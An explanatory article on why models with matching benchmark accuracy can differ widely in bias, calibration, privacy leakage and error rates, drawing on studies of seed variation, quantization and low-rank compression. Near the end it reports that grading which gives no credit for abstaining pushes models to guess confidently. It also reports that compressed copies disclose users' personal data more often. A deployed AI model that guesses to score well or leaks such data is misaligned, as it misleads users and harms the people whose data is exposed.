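# Why two foundation models with similar benchmark accuracy can differ widely in real-world acceptability

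## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves open

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Buyers and researchers commonly compare these models by benchmark accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly on a fixed test with known answers. Two models can have almost the same accuracy and still differ a good deal in how often they treat groups of people unequally, leak private data, mislead users or give dangerous help. The reasons are partly arithmetic and partly to do with how developers train models.

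Two widely used benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines, and GPQA, with 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A model that answers 381 of the GPQA questions correctly has an accuracy of 85%. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, observe that people often take similar scores on such tests as a sign that the models are interchangeable.

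In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words over a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. Post-training, which follows, shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and how it addresses users. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) follows OLMo 2, an open model family, from the start of training to the end. In OLMo 2's post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, and finally is rewarded on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers make different choices at each step, so models with comparable knowledge can behave quite differently.

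A model is acceptable for a given use if the people who deploy it, use it or are affected by it would tolerate its behavior there. They have a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as invented facts, unequal treatment or leaked personal data, and the model has to stay within all of them. A hospital would not accept an assistant that leaked patient records, even if it invented fewer facts than its rival. The limits also depend on the use. A novelist may welcome made-up details that a lawyer drafting a court filing would reject.

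To test whether accuracy determines acceptability, a researcher needs a matched pair, meaning two models whose accuracy on a stated benchmark differs by less than a margin fixed in advance. The researcher has to name the benchmark because models with similar scores on one test may have very different scores on another. The researcher also has to set the margin before seeing the scores, since a margin chosen afterwards can be widened until the pair fits. Test size also matters because on 448 questions, chance alone can move a score of 85% by about three points either way.

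### What the average leaves out

Accuracy is an average over items, so it does not depend on where the errors fall. Yang and Wang show how much this can matter in a simulated drug study with 10,000 patient records and three automated annotators, each of which marked whether a record mentioned an adverse event such as a rash. One annotator mislabeled 15% of the records at random. Another was 93.6% accurate, but it missed 25% of the real adverse events among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the other patients. The third was 93.8% accurate and missed 3% of the real adverse events among patients on the drug and 30% among the others.

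The true effect of the drug in this simulation was 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression, where a higher number means more adverse events. Labels from the 93.6% accurate annotator gave an estimate of 0.37, which makes the drug look safer than it is. Labels from the 93.8% accurate annotator gave 1.43, which makes it look more dangerous. The two annotators differed by only 0.2 points of accuracy, but their labels would mislead a regulator in opposite directions. The annotator with random errors was only 85% accurate, yet its labels gave 0.62, which is closer to the true effect than either. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

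Their real data, which are messier, come from a trial of a reading program with 5,494 first- and second-grade students. Trained human raters had scored the students' essays, and eight language models scored them again. The estimates from all eight models showed a benefit from the program, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, against 0.44 with the human scores. The models were not a matched set, ranging from a small open model to much larger ones, but a model's agreement with the human raters was a poor guide to its estimate. The model that agreed with the raters most gave a rather modest estimate.

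Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose two models each misread 10 of 100 records, so both score 90%. One misses ten allergic reactions, while the other reports ten that never occurred. A clinic can tolerate the false alarms, which lead to some unnecessary checking, but may well find the misses unacceptable.

An accuracy score also leaves out behavior that the test does not cover. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared six models on 100 requests that put values in conflict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in full with all 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 with 93, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 57, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with 35. On most of their remaining requests, Llama and Opus asked a clarifying question before doing anything. A multiple-choice exam would not measure this difference. The figures are evidence that behavior varies widely, but they do not rank the models, because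 the six do not form pairs matched on benchmark accuracy and whether a question is better than an answer depends on the request.

### How far apart two equal scores can be

Equal accuracy does put a ceiling on how much two models can differ on the test itself. Let each model answer a share *a* of the items correctly, with *a* at least one half, and let *c* be the share that both get right. Each model is then alone in being right on a share *a* − *c*, so the two differ in correctness on 2(*a* − *c*) of the items. This is largest when *c* is smallest. Each model is wrong on 1 − *a* of the test, so their errors together cover at most 2(1 − *a*), and both are right on whatever remains. Hence *c* cannot fall below 1 − 2(1 − *a*), which is 2*a* − 1. Putting that value in gives

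2(*a* − (2*a* − 1)) = 2(1 − *a*).

Two models that each score 85% can therefore differ on up to 30% of the items, with one model right and the other wrong. If a company swaps one model for the other, each of these items is a "flip", meaning that a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right. The models can also give different answers on at most 30% of the items, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever their answers differ. At 95% accuracy, both maximums drop to 10%.

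Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved a slightly more general version for models that sort cases into two classes. If the best model has error rate *R* and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, their predictions conflict on at most 2*R* + ε of the cases. They said that a prediction problem has *predictive multiplicity*, a term still in use, when models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions. They also built a toy problem that reaches the 2*R* + ε limit. Four simple classifiers each get 75 of 100 points right, any two of them conflict on 50 points, and all four agree on none.

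In real data, classifiers with similar accuracy can make different predictions for many individuals. Marx and colleagues searched systematically for such classifiers using criminal-justice records that ProPublica had assembled to study COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the most accurate one made a different prediction for over 17% of the people in the data. Across all the classifiers within that margin, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people.

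Language models are not picked by such a search, so their disagreement has to be measured. If two models with 85% accuracy made errors independently, exactly one of them would be correct on 25.5% of the items (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255). Yang and Wang found that pairs of language models with comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. A score of 60% is low by the standard of late 2026, and higher scores leave less room for disagreement.

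### One training procedure, many models

Models can also behave alike on the test and differ only in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced many such cases to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples set aside at random from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one.

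*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of a photo collection in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A model can learn to label the photos by the shape of the object or by the background, and both methods work on held-out photos from the same collection. They give different answers only on photos that break the pattern, such as one of a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot select the model that will do well on unfamiliar data without a further assumption, such as that the labels refer to shapes.

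D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same architecture on the same data several times, varying only the random seed. The seed determines such things as a model's starting weights, and nobody picks it for its effect on behavior. They then gave the resulting models *stress tests*, each of which targets one property that the ordinary test set does not isolate. A stress test might score a subgroup separately, or change one word in a sentence and check whether the output changes.

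For the language experiments they used BERT, a Google model with 340 million parameters in its large version. They pretrained it five times and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models to compare. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, so the models were close to interchangeable by the usual measure.

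In the stress test, models rated how similar a sentence like "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking." A model free of gender shortcuts should give both the same rating. The researchers calculated the difference between the two ratings for each profession, then correlated those differences with the actual share of women in each profession, according to US labor statistics. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others.

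The copies were more closely matched in accuracy on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with the labor statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research on different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so reseeding one model produced about as much variation as changing the kind of model. Accuracy barely predicted which copies relied on gender, with a rank correlation between the two of 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. A developer could therefore have chosen a copy with a weak gender shortcut without losing accuracy, but only by testing for the shortcut.

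The medical-imaging experiment used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again identical apart from the seed at fine-tuning. The researchers tested them on a standard set of 3,712 cases and on 287 cases from a type of camera absent from the training data. Scores varied more between copies on the new camera, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, on all four familiar cameras. Their calibration clearly differed on the new camera, so a clinic choosing between them on the standard results would have been guessing. A parallel test on skin photographs is weaker evidence, because chance could account for most of the variation between skin types, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

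Underspecification differs from a mismatch between the training data and the world. As an example of mismatch, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged to be cancerous. Because the ink did predict cancer in the training photographs, a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and every retrained copy would probably fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model scores as well on the test as unsound ones, and each retraining produces a different set of faults. Fixing a mismatch requires different data, whereas an underspecified procedure may already be producing good models that nobody can recognize without a stress test.

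Two commercial language models differ in data, architecture and post-training as well as seed, so a gap in their behavior does not demonstrate underspecification in this strict sense. The seed experiments are only indirect evidence about such models. But if changing the seed can nearly double a model's reliance on gender while moving its accuracy by half a point, there is no reason to expect an accuracy score to determine how models with far less in common behave.

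### What later seed experiments found

The 2020 results come from an earlier generation of models and may be peculiar to BERT. In response, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), a group that included some of the same researchers, released 25 copies of a smaller BERT trained with different seeds. Their paper, *The MultiBERTs*, also introduced a statistical method for distinguishing the general effects of a training procedure from the behavior of a single copy. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended the approach to models that generate text, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

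Some of the exceptions appear when one breaks the average down by category. Yahia and colleagues tested ten of those models, each with 410 million parameters, on pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. On one of their two benchmarks, the overall rate at which the models favored the stereotype varied by 3.94 percentage points across seeds. For stereotypes about physical appearance, it varied by 19.44 points. Some of the extra spread is surely noise, because a category has fewer sentences than the whole benchmark and a few changed preferences therefore shift its rate more. The seeds that looked least biased on one benchmark were not the least biased on the other, so one cannot simply pick a good seed.

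In work on OLMo 2, the smallest model's stereotyped preferences rose most sharply in the first 7% or so of pretraining, and post-training left them largely in place. Post-training can change what a model refuses or how it speaks without changing its underlying associations much.

Seeds also affect harmful output. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmfulness, depending on the seed. These runs were matched on training setup, not on benchmark accuracy. There is little evidence for the largest models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that few researchers repeat fine-tuning on large models with different seeds because it is expensive.

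### Conflicting predictions for the same patient

All of these experiments compare scores across many cases. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, instead examined diagnoses for individual patients. They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, from blood cells to chest X-rays, with 50 copies for each combination of dataset and architecture. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The researchers counted an image as unstable unless all 50 copies gave the same diagnosis. One architecture left 1.2% of the blood cell images unstable, while another left 50% of the breast ultrasound images unstable.

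The second figure is based on a strict standard, which counts an image as unstable if even one copy gives a different diagnosis. The breast-ultrasound test set also has only 156 images, and with one architecture the copies' accuracy differed by up to 16 points without the main statistical test detecting a difference between any of them. "Equally valid" here means that the data did not show a difference, and some of those copies were probably worse. The blood-cell models, at about 99% accuracy, are much more closely matched, yet the diagnosis still depended on the seed for 1.2% of their images.

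Whether disagreement between equally accurate models is tolerable depends on the consequences of the prediction. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) give the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant can fairly complain that the decision was arbitrary. They propose finding the models that conflict most, checking on validation data which of them does worse where they conflict, and correcting that one. In their experiments, this reduced the conflicts and kept accuracy competitive.

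### Do better models agree more?

A serious objection is that disagreement shrinks as models improve. It cannot exceed 2(1 − *a*), so it must eventually fall as accuracy rises. Lockfisch and colleagues observed this in practice. When accuracy rose with a larger architecture, as it did for breast ultrasound (from 84.7% to 89.1%), predictions became more stable. Where accuracy stayed the same, stability hardly changed.

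Language models converge even in their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports higher agreement between 2026 models than between 2024 models, but most of its newer models are also closed, so the study cannot separate the effect of release year from that of being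 closed.

Theory gives a reason to expect some convergence. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity about two models that predict a number. Write *E*₁ and *E*₂ for their mean squared errors and *E*ₐ for the error one would get by averaging their predictions. The mean squared difference between the two models is then exactly

*D* = 2(*E*₁ + *E*₂ − 2*E*ₐ).

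If averaging two models' predictions barely lowers the error, their predictions must already be similar. The average of two neural networks of size *n* can be written as a network of size 2*n*, so averaging cannot help much once doubling the size no longer lowers the error much. At that point, two separately trained networks of size *n* must make nearly the same predictions, provided each is close to the best available at its size.

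This strong result applies only to averages. *D* is averaged over inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, so it can be tiny while two models still differ on a rare subgroup, and it places no constraint on images from an unfamiliar camera. Models can also agree without being acceptable. In the X-ray data of Lockfisch and colleagues, many copies gave some images the same wrong diagnosis, so comparing copies could not have exposed the error. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. About 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews if the firms had ranked people at random, compared with around 20% when they used the language models.

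## Replacing a model with a compressed or smaller version

A company that has tested a large model often wants to replace it with a cheaper one that scores about the same, either a compressed copy or a smaller model from the same family. Because the two models are so similar, the company is likely to expect them to behave alike.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which means storing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with fewer bits. A language model consists mainly of billions of weights, and developers usually release them at 16 bits each. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) uses a simple method that splits the weights into groups of, say, 128, divides each group's range from its smallest to its largest weight into equal steps, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the resulting values. Four bits can encode 16 values, so if the weights in a group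 run from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.112 becomes 0.10.

Compression greatly reduces a model's size. Cloudflare's Clef, which has 27 billion parameters, takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 17 gigabytes in one 4-bit format. Accuracy usually falls very little, and most developers approve a compressed copy on that basis. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points across five models and four benchmarks, too little for a standard checklist to flag any of the models.

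### Same accuracy, different answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues tested whether compressed models give the same answers as their originals. They quantized the chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Yi (6 and 34 billion) in six ways, some to 8 bits and some to 4. Seven of their ten tasks were quick tests with one right answer, such as exam questions from MMLU (the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro) or predicting the last word of a passage. The others were math problems, trivia and open-ended conversation.

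On the quick tests, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original for most combinations, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The copy with the most flips, a version of Llama-2-7B, also lost 2.4 points of accuracy, but answers flipped even in copies that lost little or none. A 4-bit copy of Llama-2-13B lost 0.14 points on MMLU and flipped 6.5% of its answers. On the math problems, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ matched the original's accuracy exactly, at 69.522%, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. One conservative 8-bit scheme, however, never flipped more than 1.5% of answers on the quick tests.

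To see how accuracy can hide so much change, suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly. After compression, 700 of those answers are wrong, and 700 answers that used to be wrong are right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 14% of the answers have flipped. (Two models at 80% could differ in correctness on up to 40% of the questions.) In general, if a share *r* of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share *w* from wrong to right, then

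change in accuracy = *w* − *r*, while flip rate = *w* + *r*.

A change in accuracy close to zero shows only that *w* and *r* are about equal. They may both be large.

Dutta and colleagues also tested free-form answers by having GPT-4 grade responses to 80 two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Some copies of the smaller Llama models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading. They then read the 70B model's answers themselves and found that the 4-bit copy ignored instructions more often and made more mistakes than the original. For example, when a user asked for only books published after 1980, it included one from 1954. They call this reading subjective, and they print ten of the roughly 30 examples that showed such problems.

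### Why the flips nearly cancel

One would expect compression to turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A model that scores above 50% starts with more right answers than wrong ones. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance using the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Rounding the weights shifts every probability slightly, which can swap two options at 45% and 41% but not two at 90% and 5%. Compression therefore mostly changes answers with a small margin.

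Small margins are more common among wrong answers. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme accordingly changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. The original's accuracy was 63.2%, which gives

- right answers lost: 63.2% × 5.0% ≈ 3.2% of all questions
- wrong answers changed: 36.8% × 13.2% ≈ 4.9% of all questions

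About half of the changed wrong answers, or 2.4% of all questions, became right. That is more than the one in three expected by chance, presumably because a model that narrowly picks a wrong option often has the right one in second place. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points, although 5.6% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found further support for this account in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Where the top two candidates for the next word were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it. But losses and gains balance only approximately, and severe compression upsets that balance. Khan and T's 3-bit copy of a small Qwen model had 25% accuracy, which is what guessing would give, compared with about 50% before compression.

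### Measuring how far a copy has moved

Accuracy measures what a model can do. A flip rate measures the distance between two models, which is what matters if one is supposed to stand in for the other. Dutta and colleagues recommend a second distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities behind the answers. If the original gives option *x* the probability *P*(*x*) and the copy gives it *Q*(*x*), the divergence is

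*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

summed over all options. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. In practice, researchers average it over many predictions. On MMLU, copies with a higher average divergence almost always had more flips (rank correlation 0.98).

The two measures can give conflicting results on a single question. Suppose compression moves a yes/no prediction from 55–45 to 45–55. The answer flips, and the KL divergence is 0.02. If compression moves another prediction from 95–5 to 85–15, the answer stays the same, but the divergence is larger, at 0.05. Felicio therefore prefers total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and equals 0.10 in both cases. Across the 802 copies, the share of words on which the model's first choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

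The choice of measure matters most to a buyer comparing published figures. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, where the two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of the pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1%. When both copies came from the same model and were measured on the same text, KL divergence almost never ranked them in the wrong order.

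### Newer models and a noise floor

Models released since 2024 show the same pattern. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef and a smaller related model, which pick one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Over 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of Clef got six fewer right than the original, which is about as close a match in accuracy as one can hope for. The copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 430 right that the original had missed.

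They also measured how many decisions change for reasons other than compression. Restarting a server with identical settings changed up to 0.92% of decisions in a sample of 2,400, and switching to different software changed up to 0.67%. The 4-bit formats changed 3.5% to 5.8% of decisions, well above this noise. The 8-bit formats changed 0.9% to 2.1%, so noise could explain some of those results. Software differences may also account for a small part of the 13.6% maximum from 2024, because Dutta and colleagues ran that compression method in different software from the rest.

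Compression changes more answers in smaller models. Khan and T compared 6-bit and 8-bit copies of two Qwen3 models on 8,398 questions. The copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% and 67.5% but gave different answers to 9.8% of the questions. The copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 49.8% and 49.5% but differed on 15.8%. These disagreement rates include changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues left out of their flip counts.

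A compressed model may give mostly the same answers as the original but with different scores. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, quantized LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it 9,000 yes/no questions about objects in photographs. The 4-bit copy changed only 265 answers. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" moved, on average, about 8% of the way toward the gap the original model produces when an uninformative average replaces the image. At 8 bits, it moved 1% of the way. The result did not hold when they used a plain gray picture as the replacement instead. Such shifts matter if an application uses the scores, for instance to send doubtful cases to a person.

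### When accuracy is enough

Dutta and colleagues accept that flips may be harmless if the user needs accuracy and the real task closely resembles the benchmark. For example, a company that sorts support tickets into queues might lose the same minute on every misrouted ticket, and its staff wouldn't remember how the old model sorted a particular one. In that case, 700 new errors and 700 repaired ones cancel out, as long as the new errors don't fall mainly on one group of customers. The simulated drug study by Yang and Wang showed that unevenly distributed errors can badly distort a result.

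Another argument for ignoring flips is that most occur where the original model was nearly tied between answers, so its choice was close to a guess and deserved little trust. This argument seems right, though limited. It also counts against a distinction in *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit computation, which treats lost answers as lost abilities but repaired answers as often lucky. If near ties explain flips, many of the lost answers were also correct by luck.

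But users generally see the answer without the margin, and they may have acted on that answer. A bank that has checked how its old model handles common requests cannot rely on those checks for a copy that handles some of them differently. Software teams that compare new outputs with saved ones have the same problem. Accuracy on short questions is also weak evidence of how well a model gives long answers, as the conversations with Llama-2-70B suggest.

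Flip rates cannot replace accuracy either, because they do not distinguish improvement from damage. Felicio used two methods to remove weights from Google's Gemma-3-4B. Both changed nearly the same share of the model's word choices on math problems, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Smaller models from the same family

Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 2 separately on the same text, so the smaller models are not copies of the larger ones. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all three to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The 7B model scored 89.00%, the 13B model 89.10% and the 70B model 92.30%. With roughly 40,000 test pairs, the gap between the two smaller models is within chance, so they are well matched, while the 70B model is clearly better than both.

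One of their two comparisons concerned calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts *N* predictions into *M* bins by confidence. For each bin *B*ₘ, one takes the difference between the share of correct predictions, acc(*B*ₘ), and the average confidence, conf(*B*ₘ). Bins with more predictions count for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ|/*N*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

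Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 51 of them (85%) right, then makes 40 with 70% confidence and gets 30 (75%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

On paraphrases, the matched models hardly differed, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014 for the 7B model and 0.017 for the 13B model. The 70B model was better at 0.005. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 7B model had a lower ECE than the 70B model (0.013 against 0.110), but the accuracies were nearly six points apart. When Rai and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in words, both smaller models gave about 99% on average, far above their actual accuracy. The study is good evidence that calibration varies with size, but it does not show a calibration gap at equal accuracy.

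The matched models differed more in the words they relied on. Rai and colleagues used LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. For every example, they took each model's three most important words and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets. Sharing one word out of three gives a score of 0.2, and sharing two gives 0.5. The 7B and 13B models averaged 0.17 with LIME and 0.32 with SHAP, so they typically shared only about one word.

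A difference in what two equally accurate models rely on could matter a great deal. Rai and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a smaller loan-approval model that matches a larger one in accuracy but relies on applicants' gender or religion. Their experiment did not test for this, since it measured only how much the models' most important words overlapped. LIME and SHAP are also known to be unstable. The study compares only models of different sizes, and two 13B models trained with different seeds might share just as few important words.

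### Privacy, ethics and fairness after compression

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) directly measured several harms of another form of compression, called low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million entries, while a 5,000 by 1,000 table and a 1,000 by 5,000 table together have 10 million. The thin tables keep the strongest patterns in the original and lose the weaker ones.

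The base version of Llama-2-13B was compressed by three methods and at several strengths. The table shows the range of results for the two mildest levels of compression.

| Measure | Original | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses from training data reproduced, in whole or part | 1.9% or 4.0% | 0.002–0.8% |
| Personal data from the conversation disclosed on request | 5.7% | 26–57% |
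| The same, after examples of refusing | 3.3% | 13–29% |
| The same, after examples of disclosing | 33.5% | 29–34% |
| Moral judgments correct, without examples | 52.9% | 13–42% |
| Moral judgments correct, with examples | 63.1% | 51–77% |
| Largest gap in error rates between groups, predicting income | 0.05% | 0.07–17% |

Compression improved one kind of privacy and worsened another, which a single privacy score could have hidden. The compressed copies reproduced less of their training data than the original did, probably because they had less room to store it. (The paper gives two figures for the original, and the higher one is identical to its figure for a version fine-tuned on math, but the copies are below both.) The copies were also much more likely to repeat personal details that a user had mentioned earlier.

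The ethics scores are harder to interpret. The models had to label actions as wrong or not wrong, so the original's 52.9% is close to guessing. A score of 13% is far below chance, which suggests a problem with how the copies answered, or with the scoring, more than a loss of moral judgment. The effect on fairness depended on the compression method. At the same strength, one method left the gap in error rates between groups at 0.07% and another raised it to 17%. The original's small gap may not mean much, since a model that predicts the same income for nearly everyone makes similar predictions for every group.

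Asante and colleagues suggest that compression removes part of what enables a model to refuse requests. They build on earlier work that traced refusals to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. If that direction depends partly on weak patterns, low-rank compression would remove some of it. This would explain the increase in disclosed personal data, but they did not test the explanation directly, and the base version of Llama 2 had not gone through the post-training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Their results show that compression can increase some harms while reducing others, but they do not show whether this happens when accuracy stays the same, because they do not report ordinary benchmark accuracy for the compressed copies.

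## Two OpenAI models with equal accuracy and very different error rates

Compression changes which questions a model gets right, but models also differ in what they do when they lack the answer. Accuracy does not measure this difference, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this by comparing two of the company's smaller models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

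| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right, among questions attempted | 24% | 46% |

The newer model gave nearly as many right answers as the older one and about a third as many wrong ones. The two-point gap in accuracy is at the edge of what chance would produce with 4,326 questions, so o4-mini may really be slightly more accurate. OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate a point, so the difference in their error rates may not be typical.

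OpenAI made SimpleQA hard on purpose. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that the company hired people to write questions with a single answer that does not change over time, and that most of the questions had to lead GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to give a false answer. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where both people's answers agreed. It estimates that about 3% of these are still faulty. The 75% therefore doesn't show how often o4-mini is wrong in everyday use, where many questions are easier and a chatbot can often search the web.

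### How much an error has to cost

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points. Over 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ. The newer model is ahead when

22 − 26λ > 24 − 75λ, that is, when λ > 2/49 ≈ 0.04.

So o4-mini is the better choice only if the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of 25 wrong ones. That may be true for someone trying to remember an actor's name, who can dismiss a bad guess at once, but it is probably true in few other cases.

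If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (λ = 1), o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A user with those stakes would do better on these questions without either model. The score turns negative once λ passes 0.32 for o4-mini and 0.85 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

OpenAI published the figures alongside a theoretical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that the usual way of grading models then leads them to keep guessing.

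Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by relating two tasks, producing true statements and recognizing them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and sort it with the model, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Here |*E*| is the number of possible false statements and |*V*| the number of true ones. Then

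share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, since otherwise the model could fit the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. If the model has no information about a birthday, it sorts true dates from false ones no better than chance and gets half the statements wrong. The bound then implies that nearly every date it produces is false.

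Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this using a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample gives an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Birthdays that appear often, such as Einstein's, don't cause this problem.

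Better models can remove the causes of other errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK." DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before counting, gets it right.

The bound applies only to models that imitate their training text closely, as pretrained models do. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never give a false answer. Post-training could in principle teach a model to behave more like that program.

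### Why models keep guessing

Under ordinary grading, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small *p* is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

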